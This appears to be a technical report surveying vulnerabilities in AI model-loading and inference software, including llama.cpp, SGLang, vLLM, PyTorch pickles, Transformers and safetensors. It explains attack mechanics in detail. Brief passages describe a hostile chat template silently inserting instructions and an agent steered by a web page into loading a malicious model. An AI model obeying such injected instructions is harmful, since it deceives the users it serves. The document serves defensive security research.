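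CVE-2026-43632, made public in August 2026, is a use-after-free in llama.cpp's server that doesn't require a huge prompt. An operator can set the server to unload its model after a certain number of seconds without requests, which frees memory for other programs. Six of the server's endpoints (the addresses to which other programs send requests) used the vocabulary without ensuring it stayed in memory, including those for counting tokens and applying the chat template. The code handling a request could check that the server was awake and start work just as another part of the server unloaded the model. That code would then go on using memory that the server had already released.

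Only servers that unload their model are vulnerable. MITRE's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) gives the consequence as "a crash or potential code execution". Tokarev and Itach of Cyera, who found this and nine other flaws in llama.cpp, got the server to read their data where the vocabulary had been in roughly one attempt in a hundred. They did not go on to run code, which they note would also have required a way around address randomisation. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, an entry on a closely related flaw with the same cause, describes code execution as an established result, which goes beyond what Tokarev and Itach demonstrated. It adds that the attacker's requests have to arrive in the narrow window when the server is going idle.

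The flaw's severity rating also depends on the edition of CVSS. It scores 8.1 (high) under version 3.1 and 9.2 (critical) under version 4.0.

According to Tokarev and Itach, llama.cpp's maintainers closed the report on the server flaws without a fix around May 2026, and build b9445 was still vulnerable when the pair checked it on 1 June. The pair published their own patches. The version range that MITRE's record supplies for automatic matching ends at the earlier build b9060, so a scanner that relied on it would report b9445 as safe.

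Volunteers maintain llama.cpp, and its *Security Policy* leaves much of the protection to operators. It tells people not to use the server if they can't run their models in an isolated environment or if they have to expose it to an untrusted network. It also doesn't count server bugs that can lead to denial of service as vulnerabilities, so a flaw that only lets a prompt crash the server is treated as an ordinary bug, as flaws that let a document crash Apache Tika usually are.

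### Vocabularies from strangers

Ten days before CVE-2025-52566 became public, llama.cpp's developers announced a nearly identical mistake in the code that handles vocabulary entries. The program again converted an entry's length to a signed 32-bit number before comparing it with the size of a buffer (llama.cpp, 2025). A model file with one entry longer than 2,147,483,647 bytes could therefore pass the check and overwrite memory. NVD's *CVE-2025-49847 Detail* lists build b5662 as the fix. The tokenizer's faulty comparison was in the same vocabulary code but was not fixed until b5721.

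The prompt flaw and the vocabulary flaw both require about 2 GB of data, but this is a much smaller obstacle in a model file. Many models occupy tens of gigabytes, so an extra 2 GB wouldn't look strange, and the operator downloads the file voluntarily. But real vocabulary entries are rarely more than a few dozen letters long, so a loader could refuse any entry longer than a few thousand bytes without affecting legitimate models.

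A vocabulary can also lack an entry that the program expects. llama.cpp's *Heap-based Buffer Over-read in llama_model_load* (2025) describes a model file whose vocabulary is too small to include the default number for a special marker, such as the start-of-sentence marker. The program looked up the marker anyway, read past the end of the list and crashed. The developers rated the flaw moderate.

SentencePiece, Google's tokenizer library, keeps its vocabulary in a separate file, also called a model. MITRE's *Invalid Memory Access in Sentencepiece* (2026) reports that, in versions before 0.2.1, opening a model file "not created in the normal training procedure" could cause invalid memory access. Someone would have to construct such a file deliberately or alter a normal one. Google's record for CVE-2026-1260 lists the impact as remote code execution, while Red Hat (2026) lists a crash, information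 disclosure and possibly code execution.

Red Hat's list of affected products shows how hard it is for customers to tell whether a tokenizer flaw applies to them. The main packages of its AI Inference Server for NVIDIA and AMD graphics chips contained the flawed SentencePiece, but those for Google's and IBM's AI chips did not. Red Hat released corrected packages for another product, OpenShift AI, on 4 March 2026, 41 days after Google's announcement. Red Hat says the products are affected only if they process untrusted model files.

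### Templates that could run commands

The most serious flaws in this area involved chat templates that could run commands, rather than memory errors. Developers commonly write these templates in Jinja2, a language that Python programmers use to generate web pages. A Jinja2 template can contain loops, conditions and expressions that work with Python objects. Unless the program restricts it, a hostile template can use those objects to reach functions that run commands on the computer. Jinja2 includes a sandboxed mode that blocks this, but the developer has to choose it.

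llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python programs, read the chat template from the model file and rendered it without a sandbox, as GitLab explains. A malicious model could therefore run code on the machine of anyone who loaded it and used it for chat. The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, affected versions from 0.2.30 until the fix in 0.2.72, according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34359 llama-cpp-python*. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (May 2024) gives it a severity score of 9.6. The model files use llama.cpp's GGUF format, which stores data rather than pickled objects, but that data included the template, a script that the package ran.

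In April 2026, CERT/CC's *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates* described the same mistake in SGLang, a popular inference server. The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, was in SGLang's reranking endpoint, which sorts search results by how well they match a question. The malicious model's template ran when someone sent the server a reranking request, not when the server loaded the model.

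The Hacker News (2026) credits the discovery to Stuart Beck and notes that vLLM's developers had dealt with a flaw in the same area, CVE-2025-61620, in late 2025. That flaw scored only 6.5. SGLang's maintainers did not respond while CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure, so the warning went out without a patch. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. CERT/CC recommended switching to Jinja2's sandboxed mode, which was already available.

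SGLang's flaw has a score of 9.8, which in CVSS 3.1 normally means that an attack requires no action by a user. But somebody has to download the attacker's model and load it. If that counts as a user's action, as it did for llama-cpp-python, the exploitability part of the score falls from 3.89 to 2.84 and the total becomes

5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71

which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. CISA was inconsistent on a related point. It judged that attackers could automate the SGLang attack, according to GCVE (2026), but that they could not automate the one on llama-cpp-python, according to CIRCL (2024). The difference may come from the reranking request, which an attacker can send automatically once the malicious model is running.

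A sandboxed template can still do harm because it determines the exact text that the model receives. A hostile template could add an instruction to every conversation without running any forbidden code. The user wouldn't see the instruction, and no update to Jinja2 would remove it. An operator can avoid this by supplying a template from the model's original developer instead of using the one included in a copy of the model file from an unknown source.

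### How much an attacker has to work with

The public evidence for code execution is much stronger for templates than for tokenizers:

| Flaw | Where the hostile data comes from | What researchers demonstrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-52566, llama.cpp | Prompt | Memory overflow, with code execution only a possibility |
| CVE-2026-43632, llama.cpp | Requests to a server with the idle setting on | Use of released memory, partly under the finders' control |
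| CVE-2025-49847, llama.cpp | Vocabulary | Crash |
| Undersized vocabulary, llama.cpp | Vocabulary | Crash |
| CVE-2026-1260, SentencePiece | Vocabulary | No public demonstration when CISA assessed it in January 2026 |
| CVE-2024-34359, llama-cpp-python | Template | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-5760, SGLang | Template | Code execution |

None of the advisories or research reports on these flaws describes an attack in the wild. OpenCVE (2024), a site that tracks vulnerability records, shows that the llama-cpp-python flaw isn't in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. It also lists a 61.8% score for that flaw from a statistical system that predicts whether attackers will try to exploit it. For the idle-setting flaw, OpenCVE's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) shows a prediction below 1%. These predictions fit the demonstrations, since a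 template attack runs ordinary commands and doesn't depend on timing or memory layout. But a high prediction isn't evidence that anyone has been attacked.

A prompt probably exposes much less code to attackers than an image or document does, because it is a plain string of text with no declared dimensions that might be false, no embedded files and no choice of dozens of formats. Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer library is also written in Rust, which prevents most memory-safety flaws. The reported prompt flaws are consistent with this, since one requires gigabytes of text and the other requires an optional setting.

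The exposure through model files is larger, and it depends on who chooses the model. A company that runs one well-known model from its original developer faces little risk from a hostile vocabulary or template. The risk is much higher for someone who tries modified copies uploaded by strangers, or who lets an agent download and test models by itself. An untrusted web page could recommend a malicious model, and the agent could load it without anyone checking the template.

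## Model files that can run code when loaded

A malicious pickle runs code as soon as a program opens it, whereas a hostile chat template runs only once someone sends the model a request. Training a model to resist manipulation does nothing to stop a malicious pickle, because the code runs before the model produces any output. Developers have responded with restricted loading, scanners and safer formats, and many of the best-known language models no longer come as pickles. But pickles remain common among other models, and several flaws from 2025 and 2026 let a model run code without a pickle.

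### How a pickle runs code

Python's pickle format saves an object, such as a trained model, as instructions for rebuilding it. A simpler format would store the object's contents and let the loading program decide how to put them together. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the small interpreter built into Python that follows pickle's instructions. The interpreter works through them in order and keeps unfinished pieces on a stack, adding and removing items at the top.

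Suppose a pickle holds a table of weights. Loading it goes roughly like this:

1. Python reads an instruction that names a function for building tables. It finds the function and puts it on the stack.
2. It reads more instructions, which put the numbers and the table's dimensions on the stack.
3. It reads an instruction to call the function with those values, and puts the finished table on the stack.
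4. When the instructions end, it gives the program whatever is on top of the stack.

The file's creator chose the function in step 1, and Python accepts nearly any function on the machine. An attacker can name one that runs operating system commands, and Python will call it in step 3. The program has no object to inspect until step 4, after the command has run.

The conventional flaw is in programs that load pickle files from untrusted sources, not in pickle itself. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about pickle back to 2011, and Orca Security notes that Python's documentation tells developers never to use pickle on untrusted data.

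A pickle, like a prompt, mixes instructions and data. David C objected to language models because they receive both as a single sequence. Engineers can list the functions that a pickle may call, or stop using pickles altogether, but nobody has an equally firm way to limit which text a model will treat as an instruction.

Machine learning developers adopted pickle because it was already included with Python. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which 88.3% of practitioners named Python as their main programming language. Pickle can save almost any object, so a researcher with an unusual model could store it without first designing a file format. PyTorch's developers built its saving and loading functions on pickle, and libraries built on PyTorch inherited it.

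### How many models still use pickle

Hugging Face released safetensors, an alternative to pickle, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only the values of a model's weights, so loading it requires very few kinds of operation. To measure how far safetensors had replaced pickle, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points from January 2023 to March 2025.

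By the last of these, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories still contained a pickle, and more than a fifth had no other format. The pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories on the hub. Large companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft had published some of the other pickle-only repositories.

Repositories that offered both formats had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but someone who downloads from one of them may load only the safetensors file. The 400 million figure is therefore a better guide to the danger, though it counts downloads rather than people, and an automated test system may download the same model many times a day.

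Large language models have moved to safetensors more than other models have. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them in that format. However, Kellas and colleagues found versions that other people had trained further and published with an extra pickle file containing the training settings. A company that chose a model because its original developer used safetensors could still receive a pickle if it downloaded a modified version.

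The number of hosted models that are malicious is much harder to estimate. Almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face are pickles, with hidden code that can, for example, steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the machine. Kellas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year, but a growth rate doesn't show how common such models are. For their own experiments, they gathered 84 malicious models, some of them synthetic, when Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million models. Known malicious models are evidently rare, but the number that scanners miss is unknown.

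Developers discuss the problem far more often than vulnerability databases record it. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a classifier to find 312,868 posts about security on Hugging Face and GitHub. Only 320 linked to a CVE number. They read a sample of 753 posts closely and found 85 instances of unsafe deserialization, in which developers warned each other about pickles in particular. Many of these posts concern a risk rather than a specific defect, so they would not have led to a CVE number.

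### Restricted loading and the holes in it

PyTorch's developers added a restricted loading mode in version 1.13, in November 2022. The mode still reads pickles, but it lets them call only a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights and stops with an error if a file names anything else. Users had to switch the mode on until it became the default in version 2.6.

In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which allowed a malicious file to run code even in restricted mode. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. That release also made restricted loading the default. The flaw exposed careful users of older versions, who had turned on restricted mode because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe, as OSV's *PyTorch* points out. Its severity score of 9.8, like the score for SGLang's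 template flaw, doesn't count loading the file as a user action.

Another flaw in PyTorch's restricted loading, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. A malicious file could corrupt memory during loading and possibly run code (GCVE, 2026). A list of permitted functions does not protect against a memory-safety flaw in the loader that enforces the list. PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, and a CISA assessment from January 2026 records no exploitation.

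Fixes reach some users slowly here too. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the PyTorch packages for Debian 12 and 13 as vulnerable. Debian 12's package, version 1.13.1, also predates the change that made restricted loading the default, so programs that use it have to turn it on themselves.

Restricted loading blocks some harmless models because they need functions that aren't on the list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that the restricted mode would block. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

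Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the protection off. The text-analysis library flair does so because its own models need functions outside PyTorch's list. A flair user who installs the latest PyTorch and leaves its settings alone may therefore still load pickles without restriction.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, analyses each library's source code to make a separate list of the functions its models could legitimately need. It then blocks all others during loading. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and developers would have to repeat it only when they changed the library's code. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might still find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack.

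### How well scanners work

Hubs also try to catch malicious models before anyone downloads them. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every upload, lists suspicious functions that pickles refer to, and uses two outside scanning services. Kaggle does not publicly document any scanning for malware or dangerous pickles. It relies mainly on running models in isolated notebooks on its own servers, which doesn't protect users who download a model and run it elsewhere. PyTorch Hub loads models from their developers' GitHub repositories instead of storing them.

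Most pickle scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, whereas restricted loaders refuse everything that isn't on a list of safe ones. Kellas and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Searches the file for dangerous functions | 10.7% | 6.3% |
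| ModelTracer | Watches for dangerous actions while the model loads | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Allows one fixed list of functions | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Allows a list made for each library | 0% | 20.2% |

The researchers built both PickleBall and the collection of models, so an independent test might be less favourable to PickleBall. The harmless models came from 16 chosen libraries, including several whose models PyTorch's restricted mode always refuses. That probably explains why the restricted mode refused 37.7% of the harmless models, when only 15.4% of the popular repositories contained a model it would refuse.

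A list of dangerous functions to block can never be complete, because an attacker needs to find only one that its developers overlooked. Allowing only functions known to be safe has the opposite problem, since it also blocks legitimate models that use functions not on the list.

ModelScan, which Hugging Face uses, has a false alarm rate that looks low but could still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 uploads is malicious and the scanner performs as it did in the test. Of every 100,000 uploads, 100 are malicious and 99,900 are harmless:

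100 × 0.893 ≈ 89 correct alerts

99,900 × 0.063 ≈ 6,294 false alarms

Only about one alert in 70 would be correct. The real share of malicious uploads may be even lower, which would make that proportion smaller. Users who see so many warnings about harmless models may stop reading them. Nguyen and colleagues found developers complaining about such false alarms.

Checking a scanner's warning takes work. Hugging Face's scanner marked parts of a popular flair model as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to review both the pickle's operations and flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless. The model has been downloaded more than a million times, and probably few of the people who downloaded it did the same review.

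### Models that come with their own program code

Models could still run code when loaded even if every pickle file were replaced with safetensors. A developer who invents a new kind of model has to supply instructions for using the weights, usually as Python code published with them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories with such code across five model-sharing platforms. One of its examples is DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's settings.

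Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual tool for loading these models, runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The code has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker might copy a legitimate model, add malicious code and present the copy as an improvement. An attacker who took over a respected developer's account could do more damage, because users are more willing to turn the option on for a developer they trust.

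Many organisations therefore leave the option off, and until 2026 they had good reason to think this was enough. But in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, researchers at Pluto Security showed that a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, let a model run code even when the option was off.

Every model has a settings file, which holds details such as the size of the vocabulary. The Transformers library copied every field in this file into the program, including internal ones that its developers never meant strangers to set. One of these internal fields could name a Hugging Face repository that supplied faster code for part of the model's calculations. The library downloaded and ran that code without asking the user. The developers had protected a public version of the same setting but not the internal one.

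Pluto Security traces the flaw to version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025. Version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March 2026, so the latest release was vulnerable for about six months. But GCVE (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. If Pluto Security is right, a scanner that relies on the GCVE record will wrongly flag versions older than 4.56.0.

An attack also required an optional package called kernels, which allows Transformers to use the faster code. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions during those six months and about 1.7 million downloads of kernels:

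1.7 million / 232 million ≈ 0.7%

The download figures suggest that most installations lacked the package, although they don't give the exact share of users at risk, because downloads aren't installations. Pluto Security argues that the requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because the kernels package is common on the powerful servers where companies keep valuable data and passwords. It may well be right that those exposed were attractive targets, but its claim that every setup with graphics processors includes kernels by default is hard to reconcile with the download figures.

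Exposed users had little chance of noticing an attack, because the model would load normally, with no warning. The attacker's code would run with the user's full permissions. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, lists cloud credentials and access keys among the things the code could expose.

The release notes listed the fix as a minor item, and the CVE record followed on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Weekly downloads of fixed versions did not exceed those of vulnerable ones until 5 April. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week.

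A second flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-5241, undermined the same option more directly. It affected LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two pictures. A LightGlue model can contain a second model, and when Transformers loaded that inner model, it took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded settings file instead of using the user's choice. The model's publisher could therefore allow its code to run without the user's permission. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.7 and lists only version 5.2.0 as affected.

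Attackers don't always need a flaw like these. Pluto Security also describes a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which contained a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It reached the top of the site's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. There may have been far fewer victims than downloads, because people had to run a suspicious script by hand to be affected. Still, the case shows that a malicious repository can reach many people before a hub removes it. If the repository had exploited CVE-2026-4372, loading the model would have been enough to affect them.

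### Keras and its "safe mode"

Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, stores a model as a ZIP archive. The main part is a description in JSON, which, unlike pickle, holds only data. The file can still contain code, because Keras allows a model to include a Lambda layer, a step in the calculation that the developer defines in Python. Saving the model also saves that code in the file.

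Keras's developers therefore introduced a "safe mode" in version 2.13, which is on by default and blocks stored Python code of this kind from loading. Digregorio and colleagues examined it along with Skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library. Skops also uses JSON, and requires the user to review and approve any type of object that isn't already trusted. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws across the two, each of which let a malicious file run code. These include the first flaws in Keras's safe mode to receive CVE numbers.

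Storing a model as JSON doesn't settle the matter, because the loader still has to turn a description into a working model. If the description names the components to build, the loader has to find the corresponding code and run it. A file could then cause harm by naming the wrong component, much as a pickle does by naming the wrong function. How great this danger is depends largely on how much of the model the file restores. Digregorio and colleagues compare the main options:

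| Way of loading | What the file restores | Protection against hostile code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, unrestricted | Whole model | None |
| PyTorch, restricted | Weights | Short list of permitted functions |
| Keras, safe mode off | Whole model | None |
| Keras, safe mode on | Whole model | Refuses untrusted Lambda layers |
| Keras, weights only | Weights | The user supplies the rest of the model |
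| TensorFlow's SavedModel | Whole model | None |
| Skops | Whole model | The user approves unfamiliar types |

Formats that store only weights are easier to secure, but the user still needs the code that defines the rest of the model. Libraries such as Transformers include this code for common designs, but for a new design the user may have to download it from the same stranger who published the weights. Digregorio and colleagues observe that many of the available protections move responsibility to another part of the process in this way.

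Researchers also disagree about how serious the risk from SavedModel is. Digregorio and colleagues classify it as a format that allows code execution by design. Kellas and colleagues say it permits operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, and note that nobody had observed a real attack that did so. SavedModel may be unsafe in principle but a poor choice for attackers, because pickles are much easier to use.

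Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine learning practitioners and found that terms such as "safe mode" strongly influenced how secure they felt. Someone who believes a mode is safe may load a stranger's file that they would otherwise have avoided, so a flaw in that mode can do more harm than if nobody had advertised the mode.

### Pickle over a network

The attacks described so far require someone to choose a malicious model. But some inference servers accepted serialized objects (objects turned into bytes) over a network, so an attacker could send them directly.

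One such flaw was in vLLM's feature for accepting embeddings from clients. vLLM loaded them with PyTorch's restricted loading switched on, so a client couldn't simply name a dangerous function. But a client could send a sparse array that gave a false position for one of its values. When vLLM expanded the array to its full size, it could write outside the memory set aside for the result. PyTorch used to check for false positions by default, but version 2.8.0 no longer did.

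OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) gives this flaw, CVE-2025-62164, a score of 8.8. It affected vLLM 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, and the developers fixed it in 0.11.1. According to OSV, anyone with access to the relevant part of the server could cause a crash and perhaps run code. vLLM's developers had followed the standard advice to use restricted loading, but a changed default in another project still left vLLM exposed.

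Other flaws involved ordinary pickles sent between the parts of a single service. A large model often runs as several processes or on several machines. One common arrangement has some machines read prompts while others write answers. These programs have to exchange Python objects constantly, and pickle is the easiest way to do it. Their developers often assumed that only the service's own programs would connect, so they didn't require a login:

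| Software | Optional feature that accepted pickles | Affected versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM (CVE-2025-32444) | Connection to Mooncake, a system for sharing cached data | 0.6.5 until 0.8.5 |
| LightLLM (CVE-2026-26220) | Separate machines for prompts and answers | Up to 1.1.0 |
| LMDeploy | Separate machines for prompts and answers | 0.9.2 until 0.16.0 |
| LMCache (CVE-2026-105192) | Standalone cache server | 0.3.9 until 0.5.6 |

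AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, notes that the vLLM flaw did not affect servers without Mooncake. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) and VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* both give scores of 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type only after unpacking it, by which time any code in the pickle would have run.

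In all four cases, an attacker needed network access to the service's internal ports. Operators can prevent this by making the software listen only on a private network, but that setting doesn't always work as they expect. According to OSV, another vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-47277, involved a PyTorch component that listened on all of the machine's network interfaces even when the operator had specified a private address. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround.

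Pickle is also widespread in this software. Orca Security, which reported on three pickle flaws in SGLang, found more than 20 places where SGLang's code opens pickles. Many of these may be harmless, since a program can safely open a pickle it made itself, but SGLang's developers must be sure for each one that nobody else could have supplied the data.

The most recent case is LMCache, which speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing results so they don't have to be recalculated. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported on 7 October that a single network message could run code on LMCache's standalone cache server. The security company JFrog, which found the flaw, gave it a score of 9.8. By default the server accepts connections only from its own machine, so many installations were not exposed. But LMCache's example settings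 for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, made the server listen on every network connection, so an operator who used them would have opened it to any machine that could reach it.

A firewall would reduce the danger, but any machine that could still connect could run code. An attacker who had taken over one program in the cluster, perhaps through a flawed image decoder, might have used LMCache to take over another. The official LMCache containers also ran the server as root, the account with the most privileges.

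JFrog disclosed the flaw before a fix existed, but one was available by 16 October. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with MessagePack, a data format, and accepts only types on an approved list. The developers also changed the example settings to accept only local connections and stopped running the containers as root. Installing the new version doesn't change existing settings, so operators who copied the old example will have to update their own.

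## Model files meant to hold only data

Many publishers of language models have moved their weights from pickle to formats that can't specify code to run when loaded. The two main ones are safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, and GGUF, which llama.cpp reads. The programs that read these files can still have memory-safety flaws. An outside audit found no way to run code through the safetensors reader, but researchers reported memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF reader in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

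### Checking the header against the file

A model keeps its weights in tables of numbers called tensors. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header in JSON. The header gives each tensor's name, number type, shape (such as the number of rows and columns) and the positions where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file is the numbers. GGUF follows the same general plan, but its header holds more, including the vocabulary and the chat template.

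The positions let a program read only the tensor it needs, which helps when several machines share one model. *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a post by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, reports that safetensors loads about 100 times faster on a CPU.

Whoever made the file also wrote the header, so the reader has to check it. Take an invented file with two tensors:

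| Tensor | Shape | Bytes per number | Data starts at | Data ends at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 × 100 | 4 | 0 | 4,000 |
| B | 50 × 20 | 2 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The reader can check that each shape fits the space reserved for it and that B starts where A ends. Tensor B needs 50 × 20 × 2 = 2,000 bytes, which matches 6,000 − 4,000. Both checks use only the header, so they would still pass if the file stopped after 5,000 bytes of data. A C++ program that relied on them could then read 1,000 bytes too far, into whatever came next in memory. To prevent this, the reader must also compare the last position with the real length of the file. It must also guard against overflow when multiplying, because the byte count for an enormous shape can wrap around to a small number, as the picture's size did in the imaginary decoder.

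### Rust and the safetensors audit

Hugging Face wrote the safetensors library in Rust, which checks memory access as Python does but runs about as fast as C. Before making the format their default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI had the security firm Trail of Bits review the library. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that the review took two person-weeks in March 2023 and found ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity.

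The library did not check the header against the actual length of the data. Its size calculations could also overflow, because Rust doesn't check for overflow in release builds by default. Either mistake could easily have led to an out-of-bounds read or write in C++, but the Rust program stopped with an error when it tried to use the bad position. A hostile file could therefore cause a crash but couldn't reach other memory. Dahlgren and colleagues therefore rated the library's arithmetic "weak" and its memory safety "strong".

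The missing length check also meant that the reader ignored extra data at the end of a file, which let someone make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. Rust could not prevent this. One program might load the file as a safetensors model and another as a Keras model with different contents, so a company could check one model and run the other. The auditors' report is itself a polyglot, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive of examples.

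Programs could also read the same header differently. If two entries in a JSON header have the same name, Hugging Face's reader rejects the file, Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, and a popular parser for the Go language keeps the first. The auditors advised replacing JSON with something less ambiguous in the next version of the format. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation.

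By 26 April 2023 Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The tenth concerned tensors with no elements. Hugging Face first made the reader reject them, then reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors legitimately.

The finding that could have harmed users most was in a tool outside the reader, which Hugging Face supplied for converting older PyTorch models to safetensors. The tool opened the old file as an unrestricted pickle, so a malicious model could run code during conversion. The auditors left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the tool on its own servers. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step. HiddenLayer, a security company, also shifted its attention from the format to the conversion service.

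In April 2026 safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) credits the format with preventing "arbitrary code execution risks". That is fair for the weights file, but it doesn't extend to the other files in the same repository. The flaw in Transformers, for example, let a settings file make the library download and run code.

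The audit is good but limited evidence. Two consultants spent five days on it and noted that the library's tests covered 87% of its lines but very few of the paths that a malformed file would trigger. Hugging Face then added tests for those paths. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody can prove a library has no flaws. But because the main library is written in Rust, a mistake the auditors missed there would more likely cause a crash than let an attacker run code.

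### GGUF's repeated size errors

llama.cpp reads GGUF files in C++, where nothing catches a bad position unless the programmer wrote a check. Neil Archibald of Databricks, a data and AI company, found in early 2024 that the reader's checks were insufficient and that a hostile file could corrupt memory. Willison, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, reports that llama.cpp's developers received the details on 23 January and had patches in place by 29 January. Those flaws are history, but similar mistakes kept turning up:

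| Flaw | Made public | What a hostile file can do | Affected builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-53630 | July 2025 | Make the program read or write outside a buffer | Before a fix in 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27940 | 12 March 2026 | Make a buffer too small, so that data from the file overruns it | Before b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | 24 March 2026 | Make a gigantic tensor appear small | Before b7824 |
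| CVE-2026-52131 | 1 September 2026 | Trigger an internal check that normally stops the program | b5693 and earlier |

OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the function that opens GGUF files. Eight months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) recorded another overflow in the same function, because the earlier fix "overlooked some areas". The second overflow could make the program write at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of a buffer. The attacker chooses those bytes, which makes the overflow more useful to them than one that writes data they can't control.

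Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) gives an example of how far a calculation can go wrong. A tensor that should have taken up exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could appear to need 4 MB. A 64-bit counter wraps around at 18,446,744,073,709,551,616, so a size just above that would produce this result:

18,446,744,073,713,745,920 − 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 = 4,194,304 bytes

A tensor can't be larger than the file that contains it, so the code that loads the file can reject any tensor whose calculated size exceeds the file's. But it has to check for overflow in that calculation first, because a size that has wrapped around to 4 MB would pass the comparison in almost any model file.

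The severity ratings are inconsistent, as they were for image decoders. OSV's score of 8.9 for CVE-2025-53630 is based on an attack that works over a network without user action. Lutra Security lists CVE-2026-33298 as local and requiring user action, although the attacker delivers both attacks through a model file. The 7.5 score in OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) is odder because it is based on a serious loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability, yet a failed internal check normally shuts a program down and reveals nothing.

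Some attacks only need to read memory. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, also uses GGUF files. In 2026 Cyera disclosed an out-of-bounds read in Ollama, which it named "Bleeding Llama" (CVE-2026-7482). The flaw could reveal prompts and access keys from the server's memory. According to Tokarev and Itach, it has a severity score of 9.1 and attackers can exploit it without logging in.

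### Cyera's ten findings

Cyera also examined llama.cpp itself. Tokarev and Itach looked at three places where data passes into code that manages memory by hand. One was the connection between llama.cpp and Android apps. Another was the server's handling of requests while it loads and unloads a model, and the last was the reading of GGUF headers. The work led to ten CVE numbers, and the table shows seven of them:

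| Flaw | Part of llama.cpp | What the attacker needs | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-43622 | Old sample code for Android | An app that still uses the sample | Developers removed the code in b7446 |
| CVE-2026-43627 | Memory for batches of tokens | A program that passes on a stranger's numbers | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-43628 | Choice of the next token | A request to the server | Probably unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
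| CVE-2026-43629 | Loading of saved sessions | Permission to write to the folder of saved sessions | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-43630 | Loading of saved sessions | The same | Fixed in b8487 |
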